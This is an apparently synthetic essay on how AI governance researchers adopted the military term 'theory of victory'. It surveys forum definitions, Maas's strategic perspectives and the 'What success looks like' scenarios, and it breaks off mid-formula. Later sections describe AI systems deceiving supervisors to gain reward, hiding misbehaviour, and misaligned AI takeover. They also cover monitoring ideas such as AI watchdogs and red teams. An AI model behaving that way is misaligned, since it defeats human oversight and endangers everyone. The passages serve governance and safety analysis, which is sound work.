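# How AI Governance Research Adopted the Term "Theory of Victory"

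## The military idea and the planning terms AI governance already had

A theory of victory is an account of what success would be and why a given strategy should produce it. The term comes from military strategy, where it was used for decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). From about 2022, researchers who study how governments and companies should handle AI began using it for accounts of how humanity could safely get through the arrival of very powerful AI. Like military writers before them, they did not agree on what victory meant. Some took it to mean avoiding catastrophe, others reaching a lasting condition of safety, and others reaching the end of a dangerous period.

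### The military definition

In *Nuclear Strategy*, Colin Gray (1979) asked what an American president would do if deterrence failed and a nuclear attack came. He argued that the president would have to surrender or go ahead without a clear strategy, because the United States lacked "a theory of victory in war (or satisfactory war termination)" (quoted in Roberts 2020, *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*). The country had no war aims and no picture of how the balance of power should look afterwards, so it had no grounds for choosing between ways of using nuclear weapons or deciding which forces to keep. The same problem arises in any kind of planning, since a planner with no picture of the end has no basis for preferring one means to another.

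Three decades later J. Boone Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, complained that theorists had written a great deal about how to win wars and very little about what winning is. *Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008) argues that victory is an assessment. Casualties and captured ground matter, but victory in the war as a whole depends on how people judge the political situation afterwards. A strategic victory is a favourable judgement of that situation which is "acknowledged, sustainable, and resolves underlying political issues", though much less can still count as success. Bartholomees sets out a scale that runs from defeat through losing, not winning, tying, not losing and winning up to victory, and separates how well a side carried out its strategy from whether the war settled anything. The First World War looked like an Allied victory in 1918, but most people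 now regard it as a military success that left the underlying quarrels unresolved and made some of them worse.

The same article has a shorter part on how one wins. Bartholomees takes from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, the idea that an enemy's power of resistance is the product of two things, the means at the enemy's disposal and the strength of the enemy's will:

R = M × W

Victory comes as R approaches zero, and an attacker can lower R by reducing either the enemy's means or its will. Nobody can destroy every means of resistance, so in practice winning depends on breaking the enemy's will. How to do that is much less certain. The Italian airpower theorist Giulio Douhet expected that bombing cities would break the morale of a people and its government, but Bartholomees writes that this theory "has yet to work unambiguously".

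Bartholomees wanted a theory of victory that would apply to war in general. In a footnote, he distinguished this from the work of Bradford Lee at the Naval War College, whose theories of victory concern particular contests against particular enemies. In his lecture *Theories of Victory*, Lee (2005) compared such a theory to a roadmap with many possible routes. AI governance borrowed the term in this narrower sense, as the theory behind one strategy for one problem.

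American officers learn to describe a strategy by its ends, its ways (the courses of action) and its means (the resources). In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, Frank Hoffman (2020) of the National Defense University objects that all three can appear consistent without anyone having explained why the ways should bring about the ends. He treats a strategy as an untested hypothesis, which its makers should write down so that others can attack it. *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the basic form of such a hypothesis: if we take action X, the other side will respond with Y, for reason Z, and the response will move conditions toward the end state, the lasting condition of the world that the strategy aims at. Planners most easily leave out reason Z, which is what a critic most needs to see.

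Some in the American defence world thought the new term redundant, because any strategy must already contain an idea of how it will work. Roberts replied that strategies often leave this idea implicit, which makes it impossible to test. When examined, it may turn out to be a slogan such as "peace through strength", or wishful thinking about how the adversary will behave. Stubbs notes in *Crafting Naval Strategy, Pt. 2* that the US Defense Department has no formal definition of a theory of victory, and describes it broadly as a hypothesis of how a nation will reach its objectives in a conflict.

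Gray, Bartholomees and Hoffman share two elements, a description of winning and a causal claim about how to achieve it. Bartholomees's article is mostly about the first, and Hoffman's is almost entirely about the second. Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine had both, as Marnix Provoost (2023) reconstructs it for the Modern War Institute. Winning meant a new, pro-Russian government in Kyiv. The causal claim was that deep attacks along several axes and the rapid removal of the Ukrainian leadership would make resistance collapse before the West could turn the war into a long contest of resources. Although the description of winning was clear enough, the causal claim proved false when Ukraine's resistance held, and Moscow had to change both its objectives and its methods.

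A plan can also fail because it defines victory poorly. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had a theory of victory, which was to free Kuwait, and it succeeded. But Hoffman judges that the war brought no long-term success because this aim was too narrow for the underlying political problem. Anyone examining a theory of victory therefore has to check both whether the plan would work and whether the result would be worth calling a victory.

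### AI governance and the people in it

AI governance consists of the norms, laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, from treaties to a laboratory's internal rules for testing a model. The term also covers the study of these things. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects many definitions of the field, several of which include the task of helping humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI.

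These researchers are most concerned with the transition to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Definitions vary. One in the literature review requires a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, while another requires only practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life. All of them define transformative AI by the size of its effect and leave open how the technology works. According to the review, this means planners may be able to tell that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy.

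These researchers most want to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Survival alone would therefore not be an acceptable end state, because everybody could survive and most of that potential could still be lost. For instance, a small group could use AI surveillance to control the rest of the world permanently, a possibility the literature review lists as "stable totalitarianism".

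Much of the research on these risks has come from a small community. Many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, or to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight in decisions made now. They work at think tanks, universities and AI companies, and argue in public on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where an unknown writer can draw replies from the people whose plans they criticise. A few philanthropic funders pay for a large part of the work. The biggest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. A useful phrase can spread easily in this community because the same people often write the research, read it and decide what to fund next.

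### The planning terms already in use

AI governance researchers already had several terms for planning. "Theory of change", a term from charity work and programme evaluation, means a chain of steps that leads from an activity to its intended result. For example, a think tank drafts a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents, a legislature adopts it, regulators hear of problems sooner, and accidents become rarer. Setting out the steps is useful because each one can be challenged. But the chain can stop at "accidents become rarer" without specifying an end state. A theory of impact applies the same reasoning to something smaller, usually a research project or a career, and explains why it would reduce risk. It generally starts from the assumption that less risk is better, without specifying how much reduction would be enough. A success story is a narrative of how the transition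 to powerful AI goes well. Because it must have an ending, many writers use the phrase for much the same thing as a theory of victory. But the ending may be only the moment when the first very capable system turns out to be safe, with nothing about the next system or who controls it. The good outcome may also come from a run of lucky events that no strategy caused.

The literature review records 101 definitions, across 69 terms, for advanced AI itself, and five terms for theories of change, which it says try to capture the connection between immediate interventions and the eventual goals they should secure. These counts suggest that the field had spread its attention unevenly, but they are weak evidence, since a field may argue endlessly about what to call a technology and still know what it wants from it. The review's entry for "beneficial" AI outcomes is stronger evidence, because it describes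 the concept as "often undertheorized" and in need of more scholarship and public deliberation. People in the field could explain how a project connected to a goal more readily than they could describe the world in which the goal had been met, and a theory of victory offered a way to describe that world.

### A contest that may have no opponent

The two elements of the military idea carry over to AI without much difficulty. An AI strategy can have an end state and rest on a causal claim, though it may not have an enemy.

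Bartholomees argues that the enemy has a large part in deciding when a war is over, because a victory is effective only if the opponent accepts it. Clausewitz had made the enemy's open admission of loss, shown by giving up the fight, one of the three elements of victory. Treaties and surrenders matter because they mark the point at which both sides agree on the outcome. Provoost likewise looks for a settlement in Ukraine that both sides accept as durable.

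Only some AI risks involve an opponent who could concede. Writers on the subject commonly distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risk, which is harm that nobody intends and that arises from the situation AI creates, as when competition pushes every developer to test less than it would like. Misuse involves an opponent with a will, such as a terrorist group or a hostile state, which others can deter or bargain with. Accidents and competitive pressure have no will (the W in Clausewitz's formula) to bring down, although each competitor has one.

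A rogue AI system, one that pursues harmful goals of its own against human wishes, might be an opponent in the full sense. But defeating it would settle less than defeating a state does, because another developer could still build a similar system the following year. Military theorists have met a milder form of this problem. Bartholomees observes that there is no recognised procedure for accepting a nonstate group's surrender, and considers it likely that the war on terrorism will end without a surrender ceremony.

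"Victory" may be the wrong word for AI governance to have borrowed if there is no enemy to defeat. Hoffman prefers "theory of success" for national strategies because they rarely aim to defeat an adversary and more often aim to build up institutions and apply statecraft. Most of AI governance fits that description. Roberts defends "victory" for rivalry with Russia and China, whose leaders in Roberts's view treat the conflict as zero-sum, but accepts that "success" suits grand strategy. Yet Roberts also quotes a passage that supports the borrowing. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that winning a conflict "means gaining according to one's own value system", whether or not the adversary loses. On that reading, victory doesn't require anyone to be defeated, and humanity could win against a danger much as it won against smallpox.

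Because states compete over AI, the word "victory" in an AI policy paper may still lead readers to assume an opponent the author never had in mind, most likely a rival country. A government could win that competition and then suffer the accident that AI governance exists to prevent. The just-war theorist Cian O'Driscoll, whom Roberts also quotes, warns that talk of victory in war invites "an escalatory logic". Roberts answers that a sound theory of victory must cover restraint and the peace that follows. Writers on AI can give the same answer if they make clear what they hope to defeat.

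A strategy for AI has no opponent who can concede, so it also needs some other sign that the contest is over. Two of Bartholomees's conditions still apply without an enemy. The favourable situation must last, and it must resolve the problem that caused the struggle. A decade without a catastrophe would not meet them by itself. It would count as "not lose" on Bartholomees's scale, and might be due more to luck than to policy. Existential security, a condition in which the risk has become negligible, would rank much nearer the top, but no treaty or surrender would mark it. Somebody would have to judge that the danger had passed, and could be wrong. Bartholomees ranks whose opinions count for American wars, with the American public first and the rest of the world last, but it is hard to see how to rank them for a danger that falls on everyone.

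## How the term entered AI governance writing

The earliest known dated use of "theory of victory" in AI governance is a single sentence near the end of *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a forum post that Sam Clarke published on 18 January 2022 as an overview for newcomers. Clarke guessed that about 60 people were working in the field out of concern for the very long term. Most of the post sorts their work by how close it comes to policy, but the end lists other ways to divide the field, such as by region or by type of intervention. The last is by "theories of victory", meaning "complete stories about how humanity successfully navigates the transition" to advanced AI. Clarke gave no source for the phrase and did not elaborate, remarking only that much more could be said.

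The quotation marks around the phrase suggest that Clarke picked it up elsewhere. People were already using it in two other discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them perhaps older than Clarke's post.

### Early uses on the Effective Altruism Forum

The first discussion was about farmed animals. A forum member saw a great deal of work on their welfare but no explicit path to winning, and asked what theory of victory, stated or unstated, people in the movement were relying on. The questioner suggested that victory could mean either the complete end of factory farming or enough success that nearly all the effective altruists then working on farmed animals would willingly leave for other causes. The second definition is odd because it makes victory depend on when the campaigners would choose to stop, but it suits a movement that constantly compares causes.

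Four short sketches followed. In the first, cheap meat substitutes and public disgust lead one country after another to ban factory farms. In the second, substitutes never become cheap, but people become rich enough and care enough about animals to pay extra for them. In the third, meat gets more expensive for decades while alternatives get cheaper, until alternatives cost less. The fourth is that if the people who control transformative AI care about animals, no plan they adopt for the future will include mass animal suffering. Its last step, "Magic happens, animals don't suffer", openly leaves unexplained why the action produces the result. The questioner conceded that none of the four had enough detail to be a real theory of victory.

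One respondent sorted the movement's strategies into making farms humane, ending meat eating and replacing farmed meat, and described how each might fail. Welfare reforms, for example, might move production to an equally cruel method. The respondent also asked how much suffering advocates would accept: none, a fixed amount, or a percentage cut from the 2010 level. The movement evidently had many strategies but no agreed goal. Another respondent doubted that it needed one, since advocates could keep running campaigns against particular companies if those did a lot of good for the money and other progress was hard.

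Two other posts help to date this exchange. The questioner referred to concerns about another cause that Lizka V (2021) had raised in *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"*, which came from a summer internship that year. In *What's your theory of victory for animal liberation?*, cato (2024), an anonymous animal advocate, presented the post as a continuation of a forum question from two years before, apparently this one. That puts the question in late 2021 or early 2022, either before or after Clarke's overview.

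In the second discussion, one writer said in a post that the concept was new to them and invited corrections. The post described a theory of victory as a specific vision of the actions and events in a winning scenario. To find one, the writer recommended "backchaining", which means starting from the goal and repeatedly asking what must have happened just before, until reaching the present. In the first version of the definition, winning scenarios were those in the best few per cent of possible outcomes.

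Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy and wrote on the forum as lukeprog, objected to the percentages. Muehlhauser used the term for "outcomes where we 'succeed / achieve victory'", whether these were the top 5%, the top 20% or some other share. Muehlhauser's theory of victory for climate change covered more likely outcomes than the one for AI, because success with AI seemed less likely.

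The correction matters because a percentile has no fixed relation to success. Suppose a problem has a 60% chance of being solved. A theory about only the best 5% of outcomes would leave out eleven-twelfths of the probability of success. If the chance is 2%, three-fifths of those best outcomes are failures. The author rewrote the definition to allow for "whatever it takes to achieve victory", but a later paragraph still gives the focus on outcomes above the 95th percentile as the main difference between a theory of victory and a theory of change.

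A reply refers to 2022 as the present, so this second discussion probably dates from that year, but the reply doesn't indicate the month. The discussion could have come before or after Clarke's overview. Either way, Muehlhauser was describing a habit ("I don't use", "I use") and had already applied the term to AI.

This evidence does not show who introduced the term. Clarke's use has the earliest firm date, but that only makes Clarke the first person known to have published the term in this field. Muehlhauser was using it in a consistent sense by some point in 2022 and, as a funder, regularly talked with people writing about AI strategy, so may well have passed it on to some of them. No evidence shows when Muehlhauser began using it or who it came from. The farmed-animal questioner capitalised "Theory of Victory" and did not define it, apparently expecting forum readers to know it. Effective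 altruists were most likely using the term in conversation before anyone wrote it down in connection with AI governance.

### Strategic clarity, consensus and coherence

Muehlhauser had already described the problem that later writers hoped theories of victory would help to solve. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), which does not use the phrase, explains why Open Philanthropy still could not find enough good grants to make after about six years of funding AI governance. Few people had both the motivation and the skills, and the funder lacked strategic clarity, or knowledge of which goals, if reached, would make good outcomes from AI more likely.

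These intermediate goals were more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single intervention. Muehlhauser thought only a few were clearly worth pursuing, including greater awareness of how hard it is to make complex AI systems reliably safe. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he reported very little agreement about which others would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. With more clarity about which goals were useful, Open Philanthropy could have paid people to pursue them whether or not those people shared its concern for the far future.

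For this reason the animal advocate's objection carries less weight in AI governance. Someone who is fairly sure that cage-free reforms help hens can work for the next reform without a theory of how factory farming ends. The author whom Muehlhauser corrected made a similar comparison with climate change, where better batteries are simply good, while almost any action on AI is disputed as to whether it helps or harms. When people can't tell whether an action helps, they need some idea of the outcome they want.

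Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, gave the term a definite place in this search for clarity. Maas planned a long series of posts and published the first two on 2 July 2022. The introduction, which now has the title *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, announced 15 "strategic perspectives". The second post defined a strategic perspective as a cluster of related views with four components:

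1. shared assumptions about the technology and about the politics of governing it;
2. "a loose theory of victory or impact story" about what solving the problem would look like;
3. historical analogies, for comparison or guidance;
4. intermediate goals, and actions in the near term that would help to reach them.

Supporters of the perspective that Maas called "Containing" want the world to delay advanced AI or never build it. One of them might assume that nobody will learn to make such systems safe in time, and picture victory as a world in which no one builds them. The same person might cite technologies that societies have held back in the past, and work now for an international agreement. An opponent can dispute any of these four components separately. For example, the historical cases may be poor comparisons even if the assumption about safety is right.

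Maas introduced the perspectives as slogans. Supporters of "Pivotal Engineering" prepare for a single chance to align the first artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human abilities), followed by a decisive act that reduces the risk from any unsafe systems. "Partisans" pick a developer to back in the race, and "Coalitionals" want a joint programme to avoid a race. Three of the perspectives rely on regulation: writing rules now for future systems, setting good precedents with rules for present systems, and keeping institutions flexible enough to adapt. Others involve building up a community of advisers, improving institutions generally, or changing society fundamentally first. Maas also included people who think the field should only do research for now, those who doubt that transformative AI is possible or that anyone can reliably shape the future, and those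 who think other risks deserve priority. The fifteenth, "Perspective X", was a placeholder for any views Maas had missed.

Only a few of these slogans describe what the world would be like after success. "Containing" does, and "Coalitional" comes close. The slogan "nurture a large, talented and influential community" describes preparing for decisions that other people will make later, without specifying what they should decide. Maas intended to supply the missing descriptions in the main part of the series by setting out a theory of victory for each perspective.

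The second post also divided existing research into three stages. The first stage examines how soon transformative AI might arrive, who might build it and how it might cause harm. The second lists possible responses, from export controls to laboratory policies. Theories of impact or victory belong to the third, where planners use a view of the problem to choose between those responses. By this account, the field could know a good deal about AI and have a long list of policies but still lack strategic clarity, because it had no reasoned way to choose between them.

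Maas then distinguished clarity from strategic consensus, in which almost everyone in the field shares the same understanding and plan, and from strategic coherence, in which different groups' efforts do not undermine one another. Muehlhauser had already separated clarity from consensus in a note, writing that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it spent large sums on a goal, though agreement and clarity probably go together. By adding coherence, Maas raised the possibility that the field might do well with several theories of victory at once, provided that people acting on one did not wreck the chances of another.

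Coherence is harder to achieve than it sounds, as Maas showed in replies to comments on the introduction. The field could be incoherent even if each group were perfectly clear about its own plan. People who want laws specifically for future AI would talk to policymakers openly about artificial general intelligence. Some of those who want to set precedents, build networks or prepare for the technical "exam" would rather not raise the subject, for differing reasons. If both groups lobby the same officials, each may undermine the other's work. Similarly, backing one developer in a race makes it harder to bring all the developers into a joint programme.

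One commenter doubted the whole classification, agreeing with ten of the perspectives and thinking people should pursue all the ways of making the future go better as opportunities arose. Maas accepted that the word "perspective" wrongly implied that people had to pick one, and favoured a mixed portfolio while so much remained uncertain. But Maas thought the portfolio should narrow as evidence came in, because the approaches are not equally useful in every scenario. Maas tentatively preferred a mix of research, practical safety engineering, network-building and flexible regulation. If transformative AI seemed very close and there was a reasonable chance of making it safe, Maas would switch to specific regulation and preparation for the technical exam. If the chance of making it safe seemed extremely low, Maas would switch to containment.

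This answer is more useful than a single plan or an undirected list, because it ties each theory of victory to the conditions under which someone should adopt it. Another reader asked for a list of the evidence that should change people's minds about each perspective, and Maas agreed to add one. A later commenter noted that the series had stopped after the second post, and Maas replied that the rest would probably be a long report, still in draft. The two published posts therefore contain a definition that gives theories of victory an important role, and slogans for 15 perspectives, but none of the theories themselves.

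### From a passing phrase to a reference definition

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI strategy*, published by the research group AI Impacts on 6 February 2023, described ten ways to approach AI strategy. One was to look for theories of victory, but the term still had little literature behind it. Stein-Perlman was "not aware of great sources" for this approach and offered only the 2022 forum post *What success looks like* as an illustration.

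Stein-Perlman treated theories of victory as a way to find things to do. A strategist imagines scenarios in which the future goes well, working out what "going well" means if that is unclear, and looks for interventions that would move the world toward them. The strategist then looks for necessary and sufficient conditions for victory in those scenarios and asks how anyone could bring them about.

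Another part of the post gives an example of this reasoning. Suppose victory means that AI systems are aligned, so that they reliably do what people intend. An aligned system may take more money or time to build than an unaligned one, or perform worse, and writers on the subject call this disadvantage the alignment tax. Victory then requires developers to accept the tax, and they will do so only if it falls below the limit of what they will tolerate. A strategist can therefore try to lower the tax or raise that limit. Lowering the tax is mainly a task for technical researchers, while regulation or persuasion might raise the limit. But the argument depends on the definition of victory, and anyone who worries about a small group using perfectly aligned AI to seize power will think that definition too narrow.

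This approach works backward from victory. In threat modelling, one of the other nine approaches, a researcher studies how things could go wrong and looks for points at which to intervene. Stein-Perlman considered good threat models an excellent input to a theory of victory, since they make clear what a solution must achieve, and suggested comparing good scenarios with bad ones to see where they differ. In a search for "affordances", another of the nine, a researcher starts with a government or a company and asks what useful actions it might take if somebody suggested them. A strategist who worked only backward from victory might recommend steps that nobody can take, while one who considered only the available actions might never ask whether they add up to success.

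Stein-Perlman knew of at least some of the earlier work when complaining about sources. The post links to Clarke's overview, which has only that one sentence on theories of victory. On 15 February a commenter on the LessWrong copy linked to Maas's introduction. By then the field had a passing definition of the term, a place for it in an unfinished classification and a research method based on it, but no standard account of the concept.

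The same year, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, included "theories of victory" among its terms for theories of change. The definition it gives at reference 195 is Clarke's, word for word. The review also takes its definition of longtermist AI governance from the same post, almost unchanged. In under two years, a remark Clarke made while listing other ways to divide the field had become the definition that a research institute recorded for lawyers and policymakers.

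The review also contains a revised version of Maas's definition. Its wording is too close to the 2022 post to be a coincidence, and Maas co-wrote another report in the same series. "Strategic perspective" has become "strategic approach", and the second component has changed from "a loose theory of victory or impact story" to "a broad theory of victory and impact story". The change from "or" to "and" may have been only stylistic, but it means that a planner now needs both a picture of success and a story about how their work helps. Under the older wording, the story alone was enough.

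### What each definition requires

The early AI definitions contain both elements of the military idea, the end state and the causal claim, to varying degrees.

| Definition | End state | Causal path | Military source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 2022 | A successful transition, not described further | Required, since the story must be complete | None |
| Muehlhauser's forum comment, 2022 | Any outcome that counts as success | Probably assumed, since the comment disputes only the percentiles | None |
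| Maas, 2022 | What solving the problem would look like | Divided between the "impact story" and the list of goals and actions | None |
| Stein-Perlman, 2023 | A scenario in which the future goes well | Required, by working back to conditions and interventions | None |
| *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, 2023 | Same as Clarke | Same as Clarke | None |

All five include victory in some form, but none requires it to last, as Bartholomees did for victory in war. Clarke's wording could mean that humanity "successfully" navigates the transition by surviving it, or that it must also reach a safe state worth living in. Convergence Analysis closed this gap in 2024 by making existential security the end state. Convergence's theory of victory also requires "a plausible and prescriptive strategy" for getting there, according to a summary by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses.

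The definitions also differ in how much detail they require. Clarke asks for a complete story, while Maas accepts a loose one. Hardly anything that people have called a theory of victory would meet Clarke's standard, and the sketches about farmed animals certainly would not. A loose theory is easier to produce, and Maas needed 15 of them to compare, but it may leave out the step where the plan is weakest. Hoffman's advice to write a strategy down as a hypothesis so that others can attack it supports the stricter standard, at least for the steps the argument depends on.

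Clarke's definition also differs from military usage in whose actions it covers. A general's theory of victory explains how one side's strategy will work, while Clarke's definition is about what humanity does, and no one directs humanity as a whole. A think tank or government could have a complete and plausible story of this kind and still not know what to do, because other people might control all the decisive events. Stein-Perlman's method partly addresses this by requiring the strategist to end with interventions, as does Maas's definition by pairing the theory of victory with near-term actions.

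In ordinary use, writers still did not clearly distinguish "theory of victory" from "theory of change". The long reply about farmed animals referred to "theories of victory/change" as if they were one thing. In 2024 cato titled a post with "theory of victory" but asked for a "theory of change" in its first lines. Anyone counting uses of the newer term as a sign of newer thinking would include these, even though they treat the two terms as interchangeable.

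### Documented borrowing and likely influence

Some links between these writers are documented. A comment by Muehlhauser led to a change in the percentile definition. The Institute for Law & AI's review reproduces Clarke's definition and revises Maas's. Clarke credited Muehlhauser for the idea of strategic clarity, and Maas's second post links to the same Muehlhauser essay. Clarke thanked Maas for comments in January 2022, and Maas thanked Clarke in July. Clarke also named earlier forum posts by Convergence Analysis as an inspiration, two years before the organisation published its own account of theories of victory.

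Such contacts make it likely that the term passed from one writer to another, but they do not establish the direction. Maas had discussed the subject for more than two years before publishing, so the phrase could as easily have gone from Maas to Clarke as the other way. Muehlhauser could have given it to either of them, or all three could have heard it from the same people.

Similar wording is not always good evidence of borrowing either. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues define strategic visions as broad views on "how to successfully navigate the transition" to powerful AI, which closely resembles Clarke's wording. But navigating the transition is a common phrase in definitions of AI governance, so both could have taken it from there. The Institute for Law & AI's review is stronger evidence, because it shares with Clarke the unusual demand for "complete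 stories".

The link to military strategy is the least well documented. None of the early definitions cites Gray, Bartholomees, Lee, Hoffman, Roberts or any other military author. Effective altruists already spoke of theories of change, so they could conceivably have coined the phrase independently by replacing "change" with a more ambitious word. This is not very likely, because Hoffman and Roberts had both published on theories of victory in 2020, shortly before the phrase appeared on the forum, and the people using it there had reasons to read about strategy.

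Muehlhauser had such reasons. In the 2021 essay, Muehlhauser advised readers who want to work on AI strategy to study security studies, among other subjects. A long note in the essay discusses "defense in depth", the practice of protecting something with several independent layers so that one failure does not lead to disaster. Muehlhauser traced that concept to military strategy, with references, and followed its spread to nuclear reactors, aviation, surgery and other fields before listing 17 possible layers of protection for advanced AI. This is a documented borrowing from military thought, but of a different concept. Muehlhauser, who later corrected a forum user about theories of victory, gave no such history for "theory of victory".

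One forum post mentions the military and AI discussions together. Its author, who followed AI strategy loosely, was taking a graduate class on strategy and grand strategy and said that some of the readings discussed theories of victory. The post then turned to the limits on how accurate any strategy can be when its makers have little time and its readers have even less. So at least one person interested in AI strategy had met the term in its original military setting, but the post offers no evidence that Clarke, Muehlhauser or Maas learned it the same way.

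## Victory as avoiding catastrophe

In its least demanding sense, victory in AI governance means avoiding catastrophe, however good or bad the outcome is in other ways. This view was stated plainly in a forum discussion in early 2022, at about the time of Clarke's overview. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (Nicolas, 2022) had collected arguments on whether people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) should make careers in EU policy. A commenter called Richard was doubtful, expecting states to fall back on power politics if AGI made the world more chaotic. Richard thought that governing AGI would take fast, decisive action, which the United States could manage better than the EU. Richard presented this as working backward from a "theory of victory", but added that thinking about such theories was "still so nascent" that it was worth having people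 try many routes.

Another user, tamgent, objected that Richard had started from a theory of catastrophe. Tamgent argued that someone who wants things to go well might try to make international relations more cooperative instead of treating distrust as a given. Someone, apparently Nicolas, replied that "victory" meant "avoiding catastrophic AGI", and that this could require more cooperation. Both points are fair. This definition of victory allows any means, including building trust between states, but a planner who thinks only about catastrophe may still overlook that work because they have no better outcome in mind.

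### Six success stories

In 2023, Stein-Perlman could offer only one example of a theory of victory, and it mostly treats victory as avoiding catastrophe. *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues, 2022) sketches six ways in which the arrival of transformative AI might go well. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who saw "a big vacuum" where there should have been well-developed visions of a realistic best case. The group set out to fill that gap, but most of their stories end once people have misaligned AI under control.

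| Success story | How the world avoids catastrophe | Main catalysts | Likelihood, in the group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A simple mechanism keeps AI systems on people's side, and researchers can see when it fails | Fast technical progress | Unlikely |
| Many measures together | Companies and regulators test and monitor so thoroughly that some safeguard catches every failure | Benchmarks, auditing firms, red teams, whistleblower protection and others | More plausible than the first |
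| Accident and regulation | A trading AI crashes the stock market, and strict new rules give alignment research time to catch up | Lobbying, publicity, field building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks | Somewhat unlikely, but likelier than the first two |
| Alignment by chance | The first transformative AI happens to be fairly well aligned, and its operators use it to work out how to align later systems | Treaties, domestic laws, steering research toward safer designs | Unlikely |
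| US-China cooperation | The great powers restrict development until international projects can build aligned systems | Treaties, control of computing power, diplomacy | Possible only if all the relevant powers cooperate |
| Apollo project | One state gets so far ahead that it can afford safety work and can pay or press others to stop | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws | Doubtful, since such a lead is hard to get |

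The "catalysts" are things that would make a story more likely to come true. Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, appear under three of the six stories, more than any other catalyst, which is a reason to fund them early even without knowing which story the world is in. Hobbhahn and colleagues also list ten variables that affect several stories at once, including how soon transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves afterwards, and how many developers there are. Five developers can agree on precautions more easily than a hundred, so the cooperative stories are much less promising if AI becomes cheap enough for many developers to build.

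One commenter doubted that a major accident would have the effect the third story depends on. Other governments might blame the state responsible and fix only the weakness it exposed. New rules would probably restrict the use of AI in just one field, leaving companies free to develop larger models. If so, the accident would do little to prevent a takeover by a system still in the laboratory.

Another commenter questioned the ending of the first story, because even if alignment is easy, the first people to build an aligned transformative AI might have bad intentions, or might mean well but have no idea what to do with it. The commenter thought a full success story should cover both possibilities. One of the writers accepted the criticism and explained that the post kept to the alignment problem to limit its length. When asked how stable these successes would be, a writer answered that the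 most likely outcome was a mixture of approaches that never felt fully secure, with norms that most countries followed and a constant chance that a small disturbance would upset everything. The writer could see no realistic scenario more stable than the present situation with nuclear weapons.

### Avoiding catastrophe by luck

Karnofsky's earlier success stories relied on a leading AI company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) asked what would happen without those choices. He assumed essentially no further growth in the communities working on misaligned AI and no surprising insights from them, but still gave the world a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

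Success would require luck at two stages. At the first, developers build AI of roughly human ability, and it has to be safe. Karnofsky thought danger was likely by default, but that much depended on things nobody could yet predict. Human supervisors might judge the AI's work accurately enough that it rarely gained by deceiving them. They might approve each step of a task as well as the final result, which would make them less likely to reward hidden misbehaviour. A system that had learned many human concepts might also more naturally learn to do what its supervisor hoped for than to maximise its reward by any means. Safeguards that need few resources could improve the odds. For example, a company might train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, and have people investigate a random sample of the arguments in depth.

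The second stage begins once safe systems exist, and is needed because somebody could still build a stronger, less safe one. Karnofsky hoped that by then safe systems would greatly outnumber unsafe ones and could do much of the research and monitoring. They might find a cheap method of alignment that also works for stronger AI, or help demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments would impose strict standards. They might also patch so many security holes that people could contain even very capable systems.

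Karnofsky considered three objections. AI might far surpass human ability before anyone had safe systems to help. Human-level ability might be hard to achieve without ambitious, misaligned goals. And a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered, because attack is easier than defence. Karnofsky put each below 50%, but the combined risk could still be high. If each objection independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one was enough to bring disaster, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

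Karnofsky's underlying general impression was that most successful human efforts look terrible from close up. His examples included the eradication of smallpox and the fact that no nuclear weapon had been detonated since 1945 except in tests. In July 2025, by then working at the AI company Anthropic, he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that humanity's handling of AI rated close to 0 out of 10. He still gave things a roughly 50% chance of going well even if people remained reckless, but stressed that they were taking far more risk than they should. His earlier figure was only a lower limit on the chance of avoiding takeover under deliberately poor conditions, so the difference doesn't show that he had become more optimistic.

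This is incomplete as a theory of victory because it leaves to luck much of what a strategy should achieve. But Karnofsky used it to argue about where to direct effort. Some people believed that only a miracle could save the world, so they cared only about gaining time for one and finding the brilliant people who might produce it. If luck might be enough, modest gains in monitoring, security or even reputation with regulators are also worth having, since each could turn a narrow failure into a success.

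### The mathematics of victory or doom

Call a class of futures a "world", such as the futures in which human-level AI arrives around 2030. If every future is either a victory or a doom, each world has a single probability of victory, p, and a strategist can ask where extra work would raise p the most. In a footnote, Stein-Perlman suggested that work on a world with a given p is perhaps 4p(1 − p) times as tractable as work on a world where p is 50%.

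The formula follows from two assumptions. Work adds steadily to how well prepared a world is, and the probability of victory rises with preparedness, x, along a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With x measured in suitable units, so that x = 0 is the point of even odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope of the curve gives the effect of a little more work:

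dp/dx = p(1 − p)

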